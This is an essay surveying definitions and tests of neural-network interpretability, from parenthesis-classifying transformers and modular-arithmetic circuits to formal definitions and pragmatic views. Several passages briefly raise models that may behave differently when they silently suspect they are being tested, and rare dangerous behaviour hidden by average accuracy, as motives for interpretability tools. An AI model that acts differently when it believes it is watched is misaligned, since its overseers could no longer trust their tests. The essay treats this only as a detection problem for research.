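Knowing a model's internals should help prediction most when models behave alike on every available example. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which passes the first rule but fails the second.

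All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, so their outputs on those strings could not show which rule they would apply to the new strings. The researchers looked at the attention heads instead. In some models, a head separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest, which is information needed to check nesting. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The heads added information beyond what the training settings predicted.

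Labels for these heads would fail some causal tests. When the researchers disabled the heads, certain types turned out to have made the model less likely to follow the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that it would. In a second set of models, which turned English statements into questions, a similar pattern predicted that a model would follow the rule, but disabling the heads did not change its behaviour. A part can evidently be a sign of how a model works without being the cause, much as a symptom can identify a disease. A label for such a part supports predictions about new inputs but not about the effect of changing the part.

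In this case a tester could have found out which rule each model follows by running it on a few strings like "())(". The heads are useful to someone who doesn't know which inputs would distinguish the rules, or who can't obtain them. People auditing a large model are often in this position, but the evidence so far comes from small models with two or three possible rules.

### Experts and rare failures

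Most of the human participants had little experience with models. Colin and colleagues recruited online workers for tasks of five to eight minutes, and Hase and Bansal required one course in computer science or statistics. A researcher who spends weeks on one network might get much more from its labels. Testing this would require application-grounded evaluation, in which real auditors look for real faults. For such tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing any automatic explanation with one a person wrote for the same task.

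The tasks are also narrow. Predicting a yes or no about a patient record is very different from predicting what an agent will do over several hours. In most of these experiments, anyone with access to the model could have run it on the new input instead of predicting its output. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat their test as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour.

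Average accuracy is especially uninformative about rare failures. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in 10,000. Someone who always predicts safe behaviour is right 99.99% of the time, and an explanation that revealed every dangerous input would raise their accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. An explanation could also raise average accuracy by ten points without revealing any of these inputs. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may give too little assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The experiments on Gemma covered only behaviour that appeared in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, so they left out rare behaviour.

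## Kinds of model judged by each definition

People often rank kinds of model by interpretability, with linear models and decision trees near the top and neural networks at the bottom. The labelling and reasoning definitions give different rankings, and under either definition a model's size can matter more than its kind.

| Model | Labelling definition | Reasoning definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
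| Small linear model on named inputs | Yes. Its only internal nodes are products such as weight × age, and each has an obvious meaning. | Yes for most questions, because people can read ranges and trends off the coefficients. |
| Decision tree on raw pixels | Barely. A node means "pixel 406 is bright", which matches no ordinary concept. | Yes if the tree is small. |
| Small Bayes net | Yes, if it keeps its labels and they are correct. | Yes, with or without labels. |
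| Bayes net with a billion labelled nodes | Yes, by assumption. | Only for some questions, mostly about small parts of it. |
| Trained neural network | In part. Many nodes have labels that pass some tests. | Yes for a few tiny networks, hardly at all for large ones. |
| Large human-written program | Mostly. Programmers named the variables, but a name can be wrong. | Yes for single components, often not for the whole. |

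A decision tree on pixels lacks meaningful internal parts, but people can reason about it without black-box experiments. None of its nodes stands for an ear or a tail, yet tracing one image through the tree shows how it will classify every image that matches at the few pixels checked. A neural network trained on animal pictures might have a good ear detector, but tracing one image through it might not show how it will classify any others.

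### The green-pixel detector

In the LessWrong dispute over the green-pixel tree detector, Alex Khripin, who proposed the example, applied the reasoning definition. Wentworth applied a grounded form of the labelling definition, which requires a tree detector to respond robustly to trees.

Suppose the detector reports a tree whenever more than 30% of the pixels are green. Without running it, we can tell that it will miss a bare oak and report a tree in a photograph of a football pitch. We can also tell that changing one pixel in a million-pixel photograph could change the result only if the green share was already almost exactly 30%, because one pixel shifts that share by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The detector therefore easily passes the reasoning definition, at least for a user who knows that the inputs are colours and that oaks lose their leaves.

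Khripin replied to Wentworth that every system has failure modes, and that a tree detector that works only in daylight is still usable. This is a fair objection to the word "robustly", because no tree detector is right in all conditions, and even a person can fail to recognize a tree at night. A grounded label therefore needs a stated range, such as "tree in leaf, by daylight". The green-pixel detector would fail even within that range, because it also labels grass football pitches as trees.

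A well-trained neural network would probably get the opposite verdicts. It could recognise trees in every season and so deserve its label, but its users couldn't say in advance where it would fail. In Khripin's example, it might fail on a species that was rare in the training images. If it decides that a particular sequoia is not a tree, nobody may be able to say why. Someone counting trees in photographs would still prefer the network, but Khripin had safety systems in mind, where engineers need to bound the effect of every input, including readings from a broken sensor.

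### A billion labelled nodes

Another participant in the thread imagined the opposite case, in which someone converts a deep network into a Bayes net with a billion nodes and gives each node an accurate description a few paragraphs long. This model fully satisfies the labelling definition, but reading the descriptions at one a minute would take about 1,900 years. The participant would not trust such a model with critical decisions, and guessed that if using big models safely required 1,000 more units of understanding, the conversion would supply one to five. The scale is invented, but the low estimate seems reasonable.

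Even when the nodes of a Bayes net are labelled, reasoning with it still requires combining them. In the sprinkler network, finding the chance of a wet sidewalk on a spring day means adding up four probabilities, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler, and each further unobserved yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Algorithms that use the arrows are much faster when each variable has few neighbours, but no known method is efficient for every Bayes net.

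Some questions remain easy because they depend only on the arrows, such as whether an applicant's religion can affect a loan decision other than through income. A computer can check this by following the arrows from the religion node to the decision node, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. An auditor uses the labels to choose which nodes to check and the arrows to find the answer. But if 99.9% of a billion labels are right, a million are wrong, and the route might run through a mislabelled node.

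A commenter under *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* thought programmers would never have time to write a billion labels. Language models now label millions of neurons, so writing labels is becoming less of an obstacle than reasoning with them.

### A network that adds on a circle

The parts researchers find in a network may have precise meanings that match no everyday concept. The standard example is a small transformer that does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 50 = 37, and worked out its method from the weights and activations (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

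The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then combines the angles of a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos(x)cos(y) − sin(x)sin(y)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

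The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer makes a + b − c equal to 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle. Each cosine is then 1, so the score is 5 if the five frequencies have equal weight. For the wrong answer 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, so using several circles widens the gap between them.

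Nanda and colleagues tested these labels by intervening on the network, and the results supported them. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the network's already tiny error by 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while keeping only those frequencies reduced it by 70%.

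Under the labelling definition, whether these parts count as meaningful depends on who has to understand the labels. The label "cosine at frequency 14" would mean nothing to most people, but an engineer who works with signals would understand it immediately. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the algorithm "completely understandable". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as representing numbers as rotations and composing the rotations, which anyone who can read a clock should be able to follow. It seems best to count such labels as meaningful, because a definition that excluded technical concepts would also exclude most of what engineers know about ordinary machines.

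The label "cosine at frequency 14" is much easier to ground than "tree", but only because the task involves nothing except numbers. It refers to a function of the input that researchers can check on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, while "tree" refers to something outside the model, and nobody can check a tree detector's label against every tree.

### Labels around an unexplained step

The Fourier labels left part of the calculation unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers had described what entered the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. To check that step, they had to evaluate the layer on every possible input. The layer's inputs and outputs met the labelling definition, but people could not yet reason about the layer itself.

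Yip and colleagues studied a variant of the network that adds on a clock with 59 hours and always gives the two numbers equal attention. The neurons therefore receive the midpoint of two points on a circle. This midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of the points' angles (or directly opposite), so the neurons have to double its angle to get the sum. If the points are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the network uses additional frequencies to compensate.

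To explain the doubling, Yip and colleagues treated each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the rectangles approximates this integral, taken over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side has the same form as the cosines in the 113-hour network's score. The weights fix the position and width of every rectangle, so Yip and colleagues could put an upper bound on the approximation's error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without trying every pair of numbers. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers. The layer then also met the reasoning definition, nearly two years after researchers labelled its inputs and outputs.

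### The same neurons in another vocabulary

A network can also seem uninterpretable because researchers are using the wrong concepts. Transformers can learn both modular addition and modular multiplication, but earlier researchers found that the networks that multiply seemed to use every frequency at once. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that those researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

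On a clock with seven hours, listing numbers by their exponents as powers of 3 turns multiplication into addition. Starting from 3⁰, the powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, which are 3⁴ and 3⁵, we add the exponents to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 6 on this clock. This is correct because 20 is 6 more than a multiple of 7.

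Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy, a measure of the strength of its activity, at a single frequency. With the numbers in order of their exponents, 496 of the same network's neurons did.

Sutter and colleagues studied flexible maps that could make almost any network appear to follow an algorithm. The reordering could not do this, because it is a fixed list from number theory and is not fitted to the network. Random weights would look just as noisy after reordering, and the pattern did not appear in about a fifth of training runs from different random starts. But Nguyen did not remove frequencies to see whether the answers changed, so these labels have less support than the ones for addition.

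Whether a model is interpretable under the labelling definition can therefore change when people learn some mathematics, even if the model stays the same. The description of how networks do addition can change too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a neuron that is active at roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as a − 4, a and a + 4. Combining neurons with different spacings identifies the answer, much as a remainder of 2 after division by 3 and of 1 after division by 4 identifies 5 among the numbers below 12. This is consistent with the Fourier account, since a wave with 15 peaks over 59 numbers has a peak about every four numbers. The wave description led to Yip and colleagues' integral, while the spacing description makes it easier to see that networks with different architectures use similar methods.

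### Transformers rewritten as programs

Researchers have also tried to translate whole transformers into code. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer: selecting positions in the input, averaging the values at those positions, and transforming the value at each position separately. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) used a dialect of RASP to extract programs from small trained transformers.

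Huang and colleagues first prove that a transformer like GPT-2 has an exact translation if its normalisation steps behave linearly. The translation gives each path through the network its own variables, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove parts that barely affect the output and, where possible, replace tables of numbers with readable operations such as "find the same token". They count the result as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the model's predictions at every position scored during training.

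One four-layer model finds the most frequent character in a string. Its exact translation has 16,201,616 lines, and the shortened program has three. The program averages over the whole string to get each character's share, uses the shares as scores and outputs the character with the highest score. For the string "abbab", the shares are 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, so the output is b. A reader can tell from these lines that reordering a string never changes the program's answer. The program for another model, which sorts numbers, repeatedly looks for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote.

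Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules such as correct nesting of brackets), they obtained models that handled the longer strings, and they could turn those models into short programs. They were unable to convert models that failed on longer strings. For each task they kept the model that handled long strings best, so these results may not apply to a typical trained model.

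The extracted variables have uninformative names like "a1". However, each entry in a variable corresponds to a known character or position, so a reader can reason about the program to work out that a1 holds the characters' shares, and label it accordingly.

The three-line program clearly meets the reasoning definition, but the transformer meets it less securely, because only black-box evidence connects the two. Huang and colleagues compared them by running both on random inputs, and their threshold allows different predictions on up to a tenth of those inputs. A conclusion about every string that holds for the program may therefore not hold for the transformer. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they found for copying text works like the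 induction heads already found in language models, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

### Deep learning against logic and probability

Wentworth claims that neural networks are no less interpretable than models built from logic or probability, and that symbolic form alone doesn't make a model interpretable. The two programs for finding the most frequent character support the second claim, since both use the same symbolic language but nobody could reason about the one with 16 million lines. Wentworth also points out that a deep learner implemented inside a logic system would be just as hard to understand.

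However, a symbolic model may need fewer parameters for the same task. A commenter under *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* compares a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters to a neural network with 5,000, and calls the smaller one obviously more interpretable. If the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, neither would be interpretable. The commenter would have preferred a title saying that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". The objection holds under both definitions when the symbolic model is small, because there are fewer nodes to label and fewer steps to follow. It is weak for models that handle as much of the world as a language model does. Another participant expects flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks, unless people already understand the process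 or the data are too noisy to support a complex model.

Someone else argued that Bayes nets restrict what a model can compute. They said it would be great progress to discover that a neural network runs a known inference algorithm on a big Bayes net, even if researchers couldn't interpret the Bayes net itself, and anyone who builds a Bayes net already has that knowledge. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, but replied that neural networks and Bayes nets have basically the same structure, because both are circuits in which each node depends directly on only some of the others.

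That reply understates how much the number of connections usually differs. A layer of 1,000 neurons feeding another layer of 1,000 typically has a million connections, while a graph of 1,000 variables with three parents each has 3,000. With so few arrows, people can often rule out an influence between two nodes by looking at the graph, as the auditor did with religion and loans. The objection therefore succeeds under the reasoning definition as long as the graph is sparse, but it fails under the labelling definition because nobody can tell from the arrows alone that a node means rain.

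Developers can make neural networks sparse too. A commenter on another forum post, *Insofar as you’ve missed reality's ontology*, claims that pushing a network slightly towards sparsity leaves it about as messy as before, and that pushing hard enough to be useful makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The commenter still thinks a workable compromise may exist.

Another group of objections concerns learning. One commenter thought that Wentworth had overlooked the "learning" in "deep learning". People can understand a neural network if they choose the meaning of each neuron and set the weights by hand, and the models that seem more interpretable are often ones that people built this way. Khripin explained that such labels get their meaning from the source of each value, which might be a calendar for "season" and a sensor on the valve for "sprinkler". A trained network may override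 the sensor when that improves accuracy, or use a named node to carry other information, as the concept bottleneck models did.

Wentworth agreed that a model made of parts designed for a purpose would be more interpretable than a neural network doing the same job, but thought the difference was one of degree. Nobody can hand-write a whole model for the problems that deep learning solves, so a symbolic system for those problems would have to learn its structure, and its learned nodes would have no labels either. The objection holds for hand-built models under the labelling definition. For learned models, Wentworth's reply seems right, and the person who raised the point about designed parts also accepted that a learned probabilistic model differs from a neural network mostly in degree.

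Some large hand-built models are useful, however. A researcher in probabilistic programming listed the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. All are too complex for any one person to understand fully, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models. Wentworth thinks that variables in large programs also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that this causes many common bugs. But programmers can usually find and correct such a bug because they know what the variable was meant to hold.

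The simulators are good counterexamples under the labelling definition because nearly every variable has an intended meaning that someone can check. They are weaker under the reasoning definition because epidemiologists can explain each rule and predict the direction of many effects, but have to run the simulator to find out the course of an epidemic. Another commenter agreed that such models are useful but doubted that the approach would scale to a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated than the small models that program synthesis has produced.

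## Formal definitions that combine meaning and prediction

Several researchers have written mathematical definitions that require both that the model's parts mean something to a person and that the person can work out what the model will do. To make these definitions precise, the researchers have to specify who the person is and how that person thinks, which the forum versions don't do.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

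Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, treat interpretability as a relation between two systems. System A does the understanding, and system B is what it tries to understand. Their first definition uses only outputs. B is interpretable by A on an input x if A can also take x as input and

distance(A's output for x, B's output for x) < δ

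where δ is a small tolerance. If a person thinks there is a 95% chance that an image shows a 4, and a network puts the chance at 93%, the network passes with a tolerance of 0.05.

This measures agreement more than understanding. People read handwritten digits easily, so even an opaque digit classifier passes on nearly every image if it is accurate. The ordinary network that Pan and Zhang used as a baseline classified 98.4% of its test images correctly. But the green-pixel detector fails on a bare oak because its output differs from the user's, even though the user can foresee the mistake.

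The second definition requires the intermediate results to agree as well. If B goes through N results on the way to its output, counting the output itself, A must go through matching ones in the same order:

distance(A's result i, B's result i) < δ, for every i from 1 to N

A may have extra steps that B lacks, so A can understand B without B understanding A. In a third definition, the score is the share of inputs on which B passes. Pan and Zhang call a model completely human-interpretable if A is a person and the share is at or near 100%.

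To apply this definition, someone would have to write down the steps by which a person recognises a digit, and Pan and Zhang concede that they can't. People can break a 4 into strokes in more than one way, and they often recognise it without noticing any steps. Instead, Pan and Zhang train a small network one layer at a time, show a user what each neuron responds to, and ask whether it matches a meaningful concept. They keep the neurons the user accepts and retrain the rest. The finished network recognises a 2 partly by a sharp corner at the bottom left and a horizontal line along the bottom.

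These questions establish that the neurons have labels, but not that anybody combines corners and lines the way the network does. Pan and Zhang define interpretability as a match with human reasoning, but their procedure tests only the labelling definition, and does so on networks with at most two hidden layers.

### Translating before or after

A person doesn't have to think in a model's terms if they can translate between those terms and their own. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, illustrate this with a thermostat whose manual Donald Duck has lost. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that shows a number from 0 to 10. Donald turns the wheel to 6, and when he comes back the display shows 1 and he is sweating. He guesses that higher wheel positions produce more heat and lower display numbers. He then tries position 4, expecting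 to be comfortable, and he is.

Donald can now get from a wheel position to a verdict on his comfort in two ways:

| Wheel position | Run the thermostat, then translate | Translate, then use Donald's own theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | The display shows 1, which means uncomfortable. | Position 6 means high heat, so he will be uncomfortable. |
| 4 | The display shows 2, which means comfortable. | Position 4 means medium heat, so he will be comfortable. |

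Barbiero and colleagues call a system interpretable to a user if the two routes always agree, a property they name *inference equivariance*:

translate(model(x)) = mental model(translate(x)), for every input x

Donald can do this without electronics and without translating his comfort back into display numbers. But he has tried only two of the new positions, so the equation may hold for only part of the wheel.

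He also learned everything he knows about the thermostat from black-box experiments. A user with enough experience of a system can satisfy inference equivariance without meeting the reasoning definition.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) accept a version of this point in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They call a user's ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)", since someone can predict the output correctly without understanding how the model works inside. They therefore make inference equivariance the first of four conditions. They call the conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

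### The other three conditions

A direct check of inference equivariance requires testing every possible input, and there are usually too many, as with black-box tests. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values.

The second condition, information invariance, is supposed to make the check manageable. The model must reduce its input X to a much smaller summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

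I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), with H(Z) much smaller than H(X)

Here I measures how much information one variable gives about another, and H measures how much information a variable holds. If ten yes-or-no facts about the image determine the output, the user has only 1,024 cases to check.

A translation can also make the test too easy by doing the computation itself. Suppose that "translating" a wheel position means running the thermostat and writing down whether Donald ends up comfortable. His mental model then only has to repeat the answer, so any system would pass. The flexible maps in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues worked the same way. The third condition, concept-closure invariance, rules this out by requiring a translation to keep picking out the same objects. Translating "black" as the French "noir" meets this condition because both words apply to the same things, but translating it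 as "un" ("a") does not.

Under the fourth condition, structural invariance, the model has to belong to a family of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues use XOR as an example. A student who can think only in weighted sums has no mental model that fits it. A researcher who can also handle a bend in the line does:

x₁ + x₂ − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The same model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

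A model has to meet all four conditions, so it counts as interpretable only if it satisfies both the labelling and reasoning definitions. A small decision tree on raw pixels fails because pixels aren't concepts, even though anyone can follow its steps. A model with well-named concepts also fails if an unrestricted neural network combines them.

The second condition makes only the last part of the model easy to check, because that part takes ten facts as input. The first part, which works out those facts from the pixels, still has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. The leakage in concept bottleneck models came from the first part.

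### Turning the conditions into measurements

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) cuts the list to three conditions and assigns each a number that is zero when the condition holds. It no longer lists the ability to predict separately, presumably because that ability should follow from the other conditions.

The first condition is that the model's concepts mean the same thing as the user's. The model's scores only have to match the user's ordering. If the user thinks an enlarged apple is bigger, the model's score for "size" must go up, but the amount doesn't matter.

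The second is that the output depends only on those concepts. For a model with one output, the measure is the share of the output's squared gradient (its sensitivity to each input) that lies outside the directions in which the concepts change. Suppose a model has two inputs, z₁ and z₂, and its only concept is z₁. An output of 5z₁ scores 0, an output of z₁ + z₂ scores 0.5, and an output of 5z₂ scores 1.

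The third is that the model combines its concepts in a way the user can follow. For a user who reasons linearly, the function's value at any point must equal the average of its values at two points equally far on either side. The function f(c) = c meets this condition at c = 3, because the average of f(2) = 2 and f(4) = 4 is 3. The function f(c) = c² does not, because the average of f(2) = 4 and f(4) = 16 is 10, while f(3) = 9.

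Developers can add these numbers to the training error or choose an architecture that forces them to zero. In the paper's controlled tests, conditions built into the architecture held everywhere, while those enforced through the training error held only approximately, and only on data like the training data.

The researchers also tested existing models. They made copies of an image of a digit with steadily more red, and three vision-language models often put the copies in the wrong order. Two of these models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. The researchers also measured how far the language model Qwen2.5's answer depended on its written reasoning, and the violation was above 0.8 out of 1.

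The largest concept-based model that Barbiero and colleagues studied was Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and 101,000 learned without them. When they counted only the labelled concepts, the violation of the second condition fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 most active. Adding concepts can only lower this number because more concepts cover more directions, so a comparison with 500 random directions would make the result easier to judge. They concede that 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect or combine, but the model's predictions got worse when they kept only 16.

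So people can check parts of the definition on a model with billions of parameters. But each of these tests measured only one condition, and none measured agreement with a mental model that an actual person holds.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. The evidence comes from small language models trained on children's stories. A model that had to make every prediction from 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of an ordinary model. Adding a second, unrestricted part called a residual closed most of the gap. In the best design, the residual couldn't interfere with the training of the concept part, and changing a concept had the same average effect with the residual on or off.

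That is useful for controlling a model. But the extra accuracy comes from the residual, which has no labels, and the model performed about as badly as the restricted one when the residual was switched off. The trade-off still exists, but it seems to have moved inside the model.

### Matching an explanation to a network

A written explanation is easier to compare with a network than a human mind is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match:

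sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i, for inputs from a given distribution

where sᵢ is the value the explanation gives and xᵢ is the model's activation. This is Pan and Zhang's step-matching definition with the explanation in the place of the person. For the lookup table that adds three digits, "add a and b, then add c" is behaviourally faithful, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because the table never calculates a + b.

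A network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, so faithfulness can't be the only requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be shorter than what it explains and to use terms its reader understands. They think the best explanation depends on the reader's purpose, since a safety guarantee requires more precision than rough steering of a model. But they also argue that each model has one idealised explanation for the others to approximate, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of rival interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for a single XOR network. Even if only one of those interpretations is right, existing tests can't always identify it.

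*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which Ayonrinde also worked on, is a successor to this account. It starts with two ways to explain a part of a model, by its place in the structure and by what it does, and the two explanations must agree. A node therefore can't count as "rain" just because somebody labelled it "rain", a problem Wentworth raised about Bayes nets. The requirement also prevents two parts that do the same thing from getting different explanations just because they are in different layers.

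Gauderis and colleagues then require that a reader could rebuild each part from its explanation, within a tolerance ε:

distance(part, part rebuilt from its explanation) ≤ ε

This excludes empty explanations such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every part. They reason that someone who can rebuild all the parts can also rebuild the whole. This is true when the tolerance is zero, but with a larger tolerance, errors can grow from one part to the next. Suppose ten parts in a row each double their input, and each rebuilt part adds an error of 0.01. For an input of 0, the rebuilt model outputs 10.23 instead of 0.

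Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest. They divide an explanation's length into two parts: the length needed to describe the parts and their connections, which a computer can calculate, and the length needed to relate each part to human concepts, which depends on the reader. They then prove that rewriting a network more compactly improves the explanation, but the proof assumes that the more compact descriptions are at least as easy to relate to human concepts, which is most of what we wanted to find out.

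This approach suits existing networks better than the four symmetries do. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, a black-box model is not guaranteed to have those symmetries, and a model without them fails the definition. A measure of length and error can still rank two imperfect explanations of such a model.

The physics review *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* gives meaning a smaller role, as an aid to approximating a model's behaviour. In Newton's law of gravity,

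F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

calling G "the strength of gravity" helps a physicist see that doubling it doubles every force, without calculating anything else. The label is valuable because of the predictions it makes easier. On this view a simple formula with meaningless names is still interpretable, though less convenient, while Barbiero and colleagues would reject it.

The review puts the connection to scientific knowledge under a separate heading, explainability. Astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with formulas whose parameters they understand well, in the sense that they know how each one changes the curve, but they can't explain why the curve has that shape. The separation seems helpful because it lets us say what is missing in such a case without denying that astrophysicists understand the formula.

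### Who supplies the mental model

The machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy has argued that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability, because so much depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that their conditions refer to the user, so the mathematics can be universal even though users differ. This answers the objection only partly, because they assume the user's possible mental models "to be given", and whether a model counts as interpretable depends almost entirely on what those are.

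GPT-2 small is interpretable if the allowed operations include whatever a person can do with a pencil in four years. The apartment-price experiment suggests that even a linear model with eight features may not be interpretable if they include only what a person can do at a glance. The small language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* meet the third condition because they combine concepts linearly, but with 623 concepts and 2,000 possible tokens, they still have about 1.2 million weights. Barbiero and colleagues themselves remark that no human can process a rule with a thousand conditions.

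Inference equivariance requires only that a suitable mental model exists among those the user could hold, even if the user has a different one. Donald didn't have the right theory of his thermostat before he touched the wheel, but the definition is still satisfied because he could have had it.

Barbiero and colleagues propose using user studies to establish which assumptions suit which users. Researchers could then check mathematically, without participants, whether a model satisfies those assumptions. This is sensible, but it means the user studies have to come first. Experiments in which people predict a model's outputs could show, for instance, how many coefficients a doctor can use at once.

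For some models there may be no suitable mental model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and people could never understand it, however good the explanation. They conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of neural networks. They offer no argument for this, and say that the field will face insurmountable obstacles if it is false. Nguyen's success with the network that multiplies on a clock slightly supports the conjecture, but that was one toy network, and the mathematics was centuries old.

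### Judging methods by their usefulness

In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper writes that he has stopped caring about any particular definition of interpretability. He had drafted one under which an interpretability tool is any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. He then concluded that the word isn't fundamentally important to an engineer, because such tools are interchangeable with testing, debugging and looking at the data.

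Casper makes the case with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, finds the neurons that seem responsible and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. Somebody edits the model as her account suggests, and it starts to label gorillas as people. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He notices that the training data contain very few Black people, adds more, retrains the model and mostly fixes the problem. (According to a commenter, Google's actual solution, as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.)

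Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability is similar in spirit. Barbiero and colleagues describe it as choosing methods by how well they solve problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence, and object that this doesn't tell anyone how to design a model. The physics review is also somewhat pragmatic. It advises researchers to decide in advance what they would do with an interpretability score, and to reconsider whether they need one if they wouldn't do anything with it.

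The pragmatists are right that a definition shouldn't decide which tools people may use. Bob's fix was better, and the fact that it involved no neurons shouldn't count against it. But usefulness has to be measured too. We know Bob's fix was better only because someone could count the mislabelled photographs before and after, which was easy in the parable. Alice's explanation also failed an ordinary test, in which someone changes the parts it names and checks the result, so a stricter standard for explanations would have helped her.

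Ayonrinde and Jaburi give another reason why interpretability "cannot be a purely engineering affair", which is that its tools have theories built into them. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes, knowingly or not, that a network's features are directions and that few are active at a time. If this assumption is wrong, the tool may return tidy but misleading results, and its successes on easy problems won't reveal the error.

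Where people can observe the outcome, Casper's approach of trying the methods and keeping whichever works seems best. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues did something close to this. They measured usefulness by how well the tools helped someone predict a model, which also tests reasoning about the model. Casper's approach is harder to apply when nobody can observe the outcome. If a tool reports that a model internally represented its input as a likely test but didn't say so in its output, counting mislabelled photographs won't show whether the report was right. Researchers then have to judge the tool by how well its account matches what happened inside the model.
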